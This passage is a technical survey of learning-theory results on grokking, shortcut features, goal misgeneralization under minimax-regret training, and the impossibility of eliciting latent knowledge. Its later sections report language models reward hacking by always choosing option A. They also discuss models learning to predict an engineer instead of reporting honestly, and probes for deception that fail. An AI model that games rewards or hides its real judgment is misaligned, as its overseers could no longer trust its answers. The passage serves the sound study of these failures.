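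When p = 97 and the training set is half the table, this limit is about 52%. A program that stored the training entries and gave the average output everywhere else would account for 50%, so by squared error such a kernel method can do at most slightly better than memorization.

A network that learns features also treats all symbols alike, so symmetry alone does not prevent learning. The decisive assumption is that the kernel is fixed before the data arrive. When a network learns features, the functions it combines come to depend on the answers and can differ for each scrambled table. Xu and colleagues mention supporting evidence from Mallinar and coauthors, who observed grokking on modular arithmetic in recursive feature machines. These are kernel methods that repeatedly adapt their kernel to the data and do not use a neural network.

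Mohamadi and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network can generalize from roughly p^(5/3) entries if it fits them with a large margin relative to its largest weight. As p grows, this number becomes a smaller share of the table. They constructed a suitable network by hand from sines and cosines, much like the circle of angles. In their experiments, the kernel changed far more after the network had fitted the training data than before. Very small initial weights removed the delay but slowed training.

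The theorem's main limitation is that it concerns squared error, not accuracy. In one version of the task, the correct output is 97 for a true equation and 0 for a false one. A model that output 1 for true equations and 0 for false ones would always rank the right answer first, but its squared error would be only 2% lower than if it always output 0. Mohamadi and colleagues say that finding a corresponding bound on classification errors is still an open problem.

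The theorem also depends on the assumption that all symbols are alike. Someone who knew about the circle could choose sines and cosines of (a + b)/97 of a turn as fixed features, and a linear model would learn the table from few examples. The theorem does not cover this model because its features already encode the order of the numbers.

### Delay and discovery

"Grokking" can mean either a delay between fitting the training data and generalizing to new data, or the learning of a representation that the model did not have when it first fitted the training data. Kernel models can show the delay, as ridge regression does, but they cannot learn a new representation because their features never change. Whether linear models can grok therefore depends on the definition, much as the answer to the superposition question depended on the decoder.

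A learning curve may not show which of the two has happened, and even a simple model can have more than one source of delay. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model with the output uvx₁ + w·z. The input x₁ always reveals the label but is very small, and the inputs z are noise. The noise weights w quickly fit much of the training data, while the product uv grows slowly from a small starting value, as in the two-weight network abx. This delays generalization even without weight decay. When the number of noise inputs is close to the number of examples, generalization is delayed further, because leftover noise weights keep test accuracy low even after the useful weight has almost reached its correct value.

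In ridge regression, increasing weight decay shortens the delay, but an engineer who did the same here could prevent generalization altogether. With 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and a weak signal, the model never reached 95% test accuracy with a weight decay of 0.001, although it did with less or none.

### Testing for safety during training

Either kind of grokking can make an early safety test misleading if training continues after the test, because the model could change even if its training loss has long been flat. A model whose weights are frozen will not grok after deployment.

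If the cause is a simple delay, evaluators can often predict the change if they measure something continuous. In the ridge example, the weight along an unseen direction falls from 100% to 90% over the first 10,000 steps. Extrapolating that decline correctly predicts that the weight will reach 1% at about step 460,000. With a pass mark, the same decline could go unnoticed until it is almost complete. For a dangerous capability, recording the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer is therefore better than recording only how often it succeeds.

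Discovery is harder to anticipate. In Power and colleagues' run on division, the test loss rose for most of the delay, so even a continuous measure would have misled evaluators. Evaluators can use changes in the network's kernel or internal representations to detect that it is still learning features, but not to predict what it will do with them. The safest response is to repeat the tests on later versions of the model.

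Further training can also undo generalization. Lyu and colleagues constructed a task on which a network that is linear in its input reached 100% training and test accuracy, but after much more training its test accuracy suddenly dropped to nearly 50%, about chance level for two classes. They call this "misgrokking". The early solution used many inputs together, which suited the task, while the later one tended to rely on a few. Good behaviour that depends on the early solution could disappear in the same way, so evaluators should repeat the tests a model has passed as well as those it has failed.

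### Evidence from language models

Grokking is not guaranteed even on modular arithmetic. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that the range of model sizes that reliably grok narrows as the modulus grows. At moduli 193, 197 and 199, no sampled size showed delayed generalization in all ten runs. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking may appear only in very specific situations, which makes evidence from language models especially relevant.

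Language models normally see most of their training text only about once, so they don't spend a long period repeating data they have already fitted. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and counted a training text as memorized once its loss had become low and stayed low. Different groups of texts reached a low loss at different times, and performance on related benchmark questions improved later, so the model did not have one memorization phase followed by one generalization phase. The model had to memorize more texts before it improved on mathematics and coding than before it improved on commonsense questions.

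Li and colleagues also tracked which of the model's specialized subnetworks, or experts, processed each text. After the loss on a text levelled off, related texts increasingly used similar sequences of experts. This is some evidence that the model was still reorganizing itself, as the discovery account predicts.

The evidence for the delay is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, which partly builds a jump at about that time into the graphs. They also had to fine-tune each checkpoint before testing it. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues object that this fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the delay comes from the original training alone. They also object that Li and colleagues define grokking by training loss, without a held-out set.

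Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested them on pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is grammatical. They divided the pairs according to whether the phrase containing the grammatical contrast appeared word for word in the training text. In five of the six sets of pairs that met their criteria, the models reached 80% accuracy earlier on pairs whose phrase had appeared in training than on the other pairs. Random divisions of the same sizes seldom produced such a large gap.

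This comparison is closer to the usual one between training and test data, but it doesn't establish that seeing the phrases caused the gap. Phrases in the training text probably contain more common words, which could by itself make them easier. During the delay, the models' internal representations of grammar also came to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better and to use more dimensions, as one would expect if the models were learning new representations. But the study covers only the first 2,000 steps of training, when a language model's representations are changing quickly anyway.

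## Shortcut features: a bias proved absent in linear networks and present in ReLU networks

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) proves that ReLU networks are biased towards features that are easier to use, and that linear networks, which have no activation functions, are not. The paper's experiments are consistent with this result. However, the measure of bias used in the proof cannot detect a linear network's preference for an amplified feature. If bias is instead defined by which features a network relies on, linear networks can be strongly biased, depending on the loss, the data and the length of training.

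### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues generate artificial data with two features, one core and one shortcut. Each feature is a random number with variance 1, whose mean is μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the class. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a μ of about 1.28, and 0.85 requires about 1.04.

The researchers vary availability, a feature's ease of use, mainly by amplification. The network receives a list of 100 numbers,

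x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where z_s and z_c are the values of the shortcut and core features, and w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input but no more informative, because its noise grows by the same factor.

To measure which feature a trained network relies on, the researchers test it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features, including many where the features indicate different classes. The network's reliance score is 1 if it follows only the shortcut, −1 if it follows only the core feature, and 0 if it follows both equally. Some reliance on the shortcut can be sensible, since the shortcut carries information. The shortcut bias is therefore the network's score minus the score of the statistically optimal classifier.

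### What the trained networks did

In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. Each network trained on 3,200 examples with squared error, and the results are averages over 10 runs. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. When the shortcut in such data was amplified 64 times, ReLU networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, and deeper networks had a larger bias.

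The researchers tested the effect of the activation function separately, with both features at a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut amplified 32 times. Networks with ReLU or tanh (an S-shaped activation function) had a larger bias than networks with no activation function. One hidden layer of ReLUs was enough to produce a bias. The paper calls linear models "relatively unbiased", which is weaker than the theorem's result that their bias is exactly zero.

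They also trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features. Enlarging the circle made the network rely on it more. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, the network preferred the circle even when the square was more predictive. On photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour reduced this reliance. These experiments show that availability matters in a realistic architecture, but they include no linear network for comparison.

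### The theorem

The proof covers two-layer networks wide enough to stay in the kernel regime, so neither the linear nor the ReLU network learns features. For the linear network, the neural tangent kernel is the inner product of two inputs. The ReLU kernel is more complicated, and the researchers replace part of it with a quadratic approximation. They also assume that variation within each class is vanishingly small, so each class shrinks to a single point, v or −v, where v = (a₁μ₁, a₂μ₂) and a₁ and a₂ are the amplifications of the two features.

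A kernel model builds its prediction from functions called eigenfunctions. Under these assumptions, the linear kernel has only one that matters, x·v. The approximate ReLU kernel has two, x·v and another that takes the same value at x and −x.

To measure bias, the researchers rescale one feature slightly, recalculate how much of each eigenfunction the prediction contains, and compare the new prediction with the old one. The alignment score is 1 whenever the two predictions are proportional. A network counts as biased if its alignment is more sensitive to rescaling the more available feature than to rescaling the less available one.

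With a single eigenfunction, rescaling can only change the size of the linear network's prediction, which the alignment score ignores. The score therefore stays at exactly 1 for any positive rescaling, so the network has zero sensitivity to both features.

In the ReLU network, rescaling changes the proportions of the two eigenfunctions. The first eight derivatives of the alignment are the same for both features. The ninth derivatives differ, and the sign of the difference is that of

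(a₁μ₁)² − (a₂μ₂)².

When two features are equally predictive, the more available one has the larger ninth derivative. When their predictivities are 0.9 and 0.85, the less predictive feature overtakes the other once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's.

This effect is extremely small. For two identical features, rescaling one by 10% lowers the alignment by less than one part in ten trillion, and the ninth derivative describes only a correction to that decrease. The correction also changes sign with the direction of rescaling, so the alignment falls less for the more available feature when a feature is scaled up slightly, and more when it is scaled down. The theorem therefore explains little of the large biases in the experiments.

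Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the calculation with the exact ReLU kernel and 50 training examples, so the quadratic approximation probably did not cause it. However, they kept the variation within each class very small.

### Two redundant features

Suppose that a linear model has two inputs that both reveal the class z, which is 1 or −1. One input is αz and the other is z. The model's output w₁αz + w₂z is correct whenever αw₁ + w₂ = 1, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest pair:

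w₁ = α/(α² + 1) and w₂ = 1/(α² + 1).

The amplified input then contributes a fraction α²/(α² + 1) of the output, which is 50% at α = 1, 80% at α = 2 and 98.5% at α = 8. If the two features later disagree, the model with α = 8 follows the amplified one almost completely, with an output of 0.97 in its favour.

This satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions, although it looks like a counterexample. When the variation within each class vanishes, both features in the theorem's data always indicate the right class, so they are perfectly redundant. For equally predictive features with amplifications α and 1, the linear network's only eigenfunction is proportional to α²z₁ + z₂, which gives the amplified feature the same 98.5% at α = 8.

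The theorem and the example are both correct because they are about different quantities. The theorem is about how much the shape of the prediction changes after a slight rescaling, and the example is about reliance, meaning how much of the prediction comes from each feature. The experiments also measured reliance, so the theorem does not show that the bias they measured is absent from linear networks.

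On the training data, perfectly redundant features leave no single optimal classifier, so the model cannot rely too much on either one. But its preference for one feature still affects its decisions when the features disagree. That preference comes entirely from amplification, which the concept of availability was meant to capture.

### When amplification makes no difference

The linear networks in the experiments had little bias for a different reason. Their two features were noisy and not redundant, so only one set of predictions minimizes the squared error. Amplifying a feature by a factor of 64 doesn't change those predictions, because the model can divide the feature's weight by 64 to compensate. With these two classes, the best linear fit also has the same decision boundary as the optimal classifier, so its shortcut bias is zero.

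This argument holds only if training reaches the optimum and nothing penalizes large weights. The table applies it to the data from the experiments, with predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, a correlation of 0.6 and unlimited examples. The core feature has an amplification of 1. Each coefficient is the change in output per unit of the feature before amplification. Weight decay here adds the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error.

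| Shortcut amplification | Training of the linear model | Core coefficient | Shortcut coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To the optimum | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 64 | To the optimum | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 1 | To the optimum, with weight decay | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 64 | To the optimum, with weight decay | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 64 | Stopped once it has fitted the shortcut | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Weight decay reverses the preference because an amplified feature needs only 1/64 of the weight to have the same effect. Stopping early matters because gradient descent learns the amplified shortcut about 10,000 times as fast as it learns the core feature.

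Developers who tune weight decay on ordinary test data may make a model rely more on spurious features. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression on data with a core feature and a spurious one. They proved that the weight decay that minimizes the ordinary test loss lies in a range where increasing it makes the model learn more of the spurious correlation.

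### Cross-entropy and conflicting examples

Many classifiers are trained with cross-entropy instead of squared error. If a linear model can separate the classes, its weights keep growing during cross-entropy training, and their direction slowly approaches that of the max-margin classifier. That classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. An amplified feature provides more margin for the same weight, so it has an advantage.

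A few conflicting examples can remove that advantage. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) considers a core feature that always equals the class and a shortcut that usually agrees with it. If these are the only two inputs and the training data contain conflicting examples from both classes, the max-margin classifier gives the shortcut zero weight, however large the shortcut is. Any weight on it would lower the margin of the conflicting examples as much as it raised the margin of the others.

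Real core features, such as the shape of a digit, involve many inputs. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate such data by the core feature alone grow with the number of examples. Smaller weights are enough if the classifier uses the shortcut for most examples and the core inputs mainly for the few that conflict with it. Suppose the shortcut is 1 or −1, and fitting only the conflicting examples requires weights 1% as large as fitting all the examples. By their theorem, the shortcut then has a weight of at least 0.8. Flipping the shortcut lowers the margin by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1.

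They also found a problem that occurs even with only two inputs. Gradient descent learns the shortcut early and then removes it very slowly. What remains shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so increasing t from 1,000 to a million only halves it. When they duplicated the majority examples in an image dataset, neural networks relied more on the shortcut, although the duplicates contained no new information.

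*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested amplification in a linear model with 300 inputs. One input was a shortcut that matched the class in 90% of the training examples and was amplified tenfold. Another always equalled the class, and the rest were noise. After training with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but it classified fewer than 40% correctly in test data where the shortcut matched the class only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut to classify most training examples and the noise to memorize those where the shortcut was wrong.

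Puli and colleagues proved that max-margin classifiers rely more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the amplification is large enough and conflicting examples are rare enough. They also proved that a linear model with the same margin on every training example uses only the perfect feature, provided there are more examples than input dimensions. Minimizing squared error on these data gives that solution, because every output is then 1 or −1. The bias in this case therefore depends on the loss, since replacing cross-entropy with the squared error that Hermann and colleagues used removes it at the optimum without changing the architecture.

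### Shortcuts from majority clusters

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) finds shortcut learning in linear networks even with squared error. In its model, the shortcut comes from an imbalance in the data, such as a training set in which most waterbirds appear in front of water. The paper represents the data as clusters and treats the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) as the network's features. Features that correspond to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

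Larger clusters also have more influence after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, a cluster's direction receives a weight of size

πm/(σ² + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and σ² = 1, a cluster with 95% of the examples gets a weight of 0.49 and one with 5% gets 0.05. As σ² approaches zero, both weights approach 1 and the imbalance disappears. For this reason, Lim and colleagues consider it risky to assume, as the theorem of Hermann and colleagues does, that the variance within clusters is small.

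The two papers are consistent. This formula gives the weights of the best linear fit to the training distribution, and Lim and colleagues measure a feature's total influence on that fit. Hermann and colleagues subtract an optimal classifier's reliance on the feature and measure only the remainder. They also strengthen the shortcut by amplifying it, not by making it more common. Either way, the deployed classifier is more likely to misclassify examples from the small clusters.

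Lim and colleagues also show that controlling the margin does not always help. If a developer penalizes large outputs strongly enough, cross-entropy training reaches the same decision boundary as squared error, and that boundary still favours the large clusters. A linear model generally cannot achieve equal margins on their data because of the spread within each cluster. Equal margins were possible in the data of Puli and colleagues because a single feature matched every label exactly.

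### Is the bias inevitable?

Hermann and colleagues write that their theory indicates that shortcut bias is "an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures". Their experiments support the narrower claim that adding an activation function increased the bias under one ordinary way of training. Even in their theorem, the direction of the bias depends on predictivity. If the shortcut has twice the amplification of the core feature but μ is 0.5 for the shortcut and 1.28 for the core feature, the formula gives a bias towards the core feature.

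LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, also study networks outside the kernel regime. They analyse two-layer ReLU networks trained with a version of cross-entropy. The correct label is the XOR of two inputs, and a third input is a shortcut that agrees with the label on most examples. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first. If examples where the shortcut and the label disagree become rare fast enough as the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy on them tends to zero, even with about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without a shortcut.

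In simulations with 100 inputs and more conflicting examples, the shortcut's weights grew and then shrank, and some neurons learned XOR. When conflicting examples were common enough, the network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly, although other neurons kept the shortcut. In a simplified model of one neuron, XOR eventually overtakes the shortcut for any fixed share of conflicting examples. Reducing that share from 10% to 1% makes XOR grow about four times more slowly, so a network that still seems to rely on a shortcut may only need longer training.

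A linear network does worse than a ReLU network on this task because it cannot compute XOR. The best it can do is follow the shortcut, so it will misclassify the conflicting examples however long it trains. Nonlinearity can increase a shortcut bias, but a network may also need it to learn the core feature.

The learning rule may also affect the bias. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, conclude that gradient descent on the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours core features. Their theory assumes the network has already formed separate parts for the two features, which limits how far it applies. But in their experiment with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the bias.

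An auditor should therefore not assume that a linear probe is free of shortcuts just because it is linear. Hermann and colleagues trained only the final linear layer of a frozen ResNet-50 on the bird photographs, and changes to the background still affected which feature it used. A probe for deception could fail in the same way if nearly all the deceptive examples in its training set were about money. The auditor can check by testing the probe on honest statements about money and deceptive statements about other things. Moving the coin in CoinRun similarly tested for goal misgeneralization, the analogous failure in an agent's goals.

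## Goal misgeneralization: excluded under ideal training, seen in trained agents

If the cheese in a maze is nearly always in the top left corner, an agent can earn almost full reward by going to the corner and ignoring the cheese. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that an agent cannot misgeneralize like this if training has nearly minimized its worst shortfall in reward over all possible mazes. They then trained deep networks with methods that aim to minimize this shortfall, and some of the agents still went to the corner. The theorem makes idealized assumptions about training but covers any kind of agent, including a deep network, so nonlinearity does not explain the mismatch.

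### Conditions for learning the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues, who presented their CoinRun agents in 2022, list two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that work in new situations, and some proxy goal must match the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Almost every complex task meets both conditions. Whether an agent misgeneralizes therefore depends mostly on its inductive biases, meaning which of several equally successful solutions its architecture and learning rule tend to produce.

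The researchers expect these biases to favour proxies that use simpler features, much as classifiers favour more available features, and proxies that an agent achieves more often than the real goal. In one of their games, agents collected keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When they made keys plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

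Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. Agents trained without any such levels still missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so they had not ignored it completely.

It can also be hard to tell which proxy an agent has learned, and examining only one part of the agent can give the wrong answer. The CoinRun agents had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest at the wall where levels normally end, whether or not a coin was there, which suggests that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it and kept going right in all 114 runs that reached it.

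### Average return and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a level as a complete layout, including the positions of the walls, the cheese and the agent. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A policy's return is the total reward the agent collects by following it, with later rewards counting slightly less. Its regret on a level is the best possible return on that level minus its own return.

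A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example, since the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy loses more than C in true return. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing for some C, because an agent could go to the corner and stay there. An agent can learn not to follow the proxy only from distinguishing levels.

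Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of training levels. Since training rarely finds the exact optimum, the theory allows it to produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Let α and β be the fractions of distinguishing levels in training and deployment, respectively. The theorem about average return is that if α is at most ε, at least one of the permitted policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and loses more than βC in true return there.

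The proof constructs this policy, which follows the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so it loses at most α on average in training, which is within the tolerance.

The alternative objective is minimax expected regret. For each policy, an adversary picks the levels where that policy's regret is highest, and the goal of training is to find the policy that minimizes this worst-case regret. By the theorem for this objective, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also has a return within ε of the best possible on every distribution over the same levels, including the deployment distribution.

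The proof relies on the policy being able to see the whole level. A single policy could therefore play every level optimally, with zero regret. The lowest possible worst-case regret is then zero, so any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level.

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, and a policy that follows the proxy loses 0.8 on each distinguishing level.

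| Objective | Shortfall of the proxy-seeking policy | Tolerance | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return in training | 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Worst-case regret | 0.8 | 0.02 | No |

If 90% of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, this policy loses 0.72 on average. The average-return objective excludes it only if more than 2.5% of training levels are distinguishing. At 3%, that objective still accepts a policy that follows the proxy on five out of every six distinguishing levels. Under the worst-case objective, an agent can follow the proxy on at most 2.5% of its attempts at any level, because 0.025 × 0.8 equals the tolerance of 0.02.

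Exactly maximizing average return would also exclude the proxy-seeking policy, since even a rare mistake lowers the average. But when training is only approximate, a policy with a small average error can still have a large error on rare levels, whereas a small worst-case error means the error is small on every level.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The minimax-regret proof assumes that the agent does almost as well as possible on every level and that deployment uses some of those levels. It follows almost immediately that the agent does well in deployment, and the proof does not use the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of optimal on every distribution must have worst-case regret within ε of the lowest possible. The theorem is therefore useful mainly as a precise target for training, but it does not show that any training method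 will reach that target.

The guarantee also assumes that developers can train the agent on distinguishing levels once someone has found them, and that the reward is still correct on those levels. If the adversary is imperfect but always chooses levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

The assumption that the agent sees the whole level matters more. Suppose two levels look identical, but the reward is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. An agent minimizes its worst-case regret by choosing a door at random, which gives a regret of 0.5 on both levels. If the agent also has a regret of 0.4 on other, fully visible levels because it follows a proxy, its worst-case regret is still 0.5, so correcting the proxy would not improve the objective. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues,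 2024) describes how training stagnates once the agent reaches the lowest achievable bound, because the adversary keeps choosing levels on which the agent's regret cannot fall any further.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that chose the levels with the lowest return, and it did much worse. In most runs, about 80% of the levels it collected had cheese the agent could not reach, and the agents learned almost nothing, even on levels with the cheese in the corner. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero on a level that nobody can solve.

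### Training agents in grid-worlds

The researchers built three games on a 13-by-13 grid. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal was to reach the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, it was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese. Keys and Chests resembled the earlier game, with many chests and few keys in most training levels. The fraction of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%.

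They compared ordinary training, which drew levels at random from this mixture, with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, so it can produce many variants of a useful one. In the main experiments, these changes could move walls or the agent's starting point but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

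Agents from ordinary training misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests unless at least about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization. The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. All of them prevented misgeneralization at 1% in Cheese in the Corner, and ACCEL with exact regret values prevented it in all three games at every positive fraction tested, down to one level in 100,000.

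Each of the other regret-based methods had a threshold fraction below which its agents misgeneralized. These thresholds are visible in the average scores the researchers report for each fraction, but the averages don't show what share of individual agents failed. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

To check that these agents had the wrong goal rather than poor skills, the researchers also scored them on non-distinguishing levels and on the proxy goal. The agents did well on both. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, they still reached the corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

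### Finding the failed premise

The theorem alone establishes that a misgeneralizing agent is never close to the minimax optimum, because an agent that loses 0.8 on some level has a worst-case regret of at least 0.8. To find out why training had not reached that optimum, the researchers recorded how often the adversary chose distinguishing levels.

In most cases, the adversary chose distinguishing levels much more often than random sampling would have. But it chose them less often when they were rarer in the original mixture, and it couldn't choose any when the mixture contained none. The researchers then let ACCEL's random changes move the cheese. This version filled its collection with distinguishing levels and prevented misgeneralization even when there were none in the original mixture. Since the agent's network was the same, this is good evidence that the adversary's limited search had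 caused the failure.

Keys and Chests had a different problem. The methods estimated the best possible return on a level from the highest return any agent had achieved there during training. Suppose perfect play opens three chests, but the agent has only ever opened one. The estimated regret is then zero, although the true regret is about two, so the adversary discards a useful level. ACCEL succeeded when the researchers replaced the estimate with the exact optimum.

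A standard shortest-path algorithm can compute the exact optimum in a small maze. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because calculating it requires the optimal policy. Developers who already had that policy would not need to train an agent. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states a related guarantee that holds if the agent and the adversary reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. An adversary that relies on poor regret estimates may never reach this equilibrium.

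More training can also help by reducing ε, as expected from the theorem about average return. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents given ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With fewer distinguishing levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

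### Why training finds the proxy first

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer an explanation for why an agent might settle on a proxy before learning the true goal. They analyse an idealized learner that keeps a probability distribution over policies and updates it after every episode. After n episodes, the learner favours policies for which

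nG + λ ln n

is small, where G is the average regret in training and λ measures complexity. λ is higher when a smaller region of the weights gives nearly the same performance. The regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple policy with some regret can win at first and lose later.

If the proxy-seeking policy has a regret of 0.008, as in the earlier example, and the cheese-seeking policy has zero regret but a λ that is higher by 10, the learner switches to the cheese-seeking policy after about 11,700 episodes. If levels that distinguish the two policies are ten times rarer, it switches after about 149,000. If no levels distinguish them, both policies have zero regret and the learner never switches.

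The researchers tested the prediction in a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In a run where about a third of the episodes had the cheese fixed in the corner, the agent at first moved up or left at random. It then headed for the top left region, collecting the cheese if it was on the way, and later went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Estimated complexity rose sharply each time regret fell. Nobody yet knows exactly how the idealized learner relates to gradient descent, so this experiment supports the order of the stages more than the formula for their timing.

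### When training cannot tell two goals apart

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that success cannot be guaranteed, whereas the minimax-regret theorem rules out a failure under ideal training.

They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation. Their lemma assumes that the environment is ambiguous between the training objective and another goal that requires very different behaviour elsewhere, and that the training method may return any agent that is fully capable in the training situations. The method may then return an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations.

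Friedl and colleagues are mainly concerned with honesty. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer that are always right. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies earn full reward until the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method can guarantee an honest agent if it does not favor one capable agent over another. The result is stronger if the engineer makes mistakes during training and the model can learn to predict them, because every fully capable agent then imitates the engineer.

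When the labels are perfect, however, the result establishes only that failure is possible. The lemma holds whether a method returns the honest agent in 999 runs out of 1,000 or in only one. It depends on the assumption that the method may return any capable agent, whereas real training methods have inductive biases that could favour either goal. Likewise, the theorem about average return shows that a misgeneralizing policy is permitted, but not that training will select it.

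The experiments with the dish show how much the bias can matter. In the main runs, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Adding copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents. The theorem gives the same result in all these cases, because the copies added no information and left the fraction of distinguishing levels unchanged.

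Language models trained on the same ambiguous reward also generalize differently. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was correct on every question, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family kept high accuracy after the same training. Size alone does not explain the difference, since one of these Qwen models was slightly smaller than the Llama model.

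Some models still worked out the right answer and then chose A. An automated judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in about 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while a simpler check that compared only the final numbers found this in 19%. By either measure, the model had kept at least some of its ability.

Adding distinguishing examples afterwards only partly fixed the problem. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects. That test had only 50 questions, but the gap is large. A developer who checked only the mathematics questions could miss a preference that remained on other subjects.

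### Predicting the goal from the training history

Proofs of possibility do not show which goal an agent will learn, so Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents had one goal, and the other 96 had two in succession. Brown and Young then had each agent choose between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes the agent had never seen.

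These choices were fairly consistent, even though the training reward did not determine them. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score similar to a chess rating. In pairs left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often about 90% of the time. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second.

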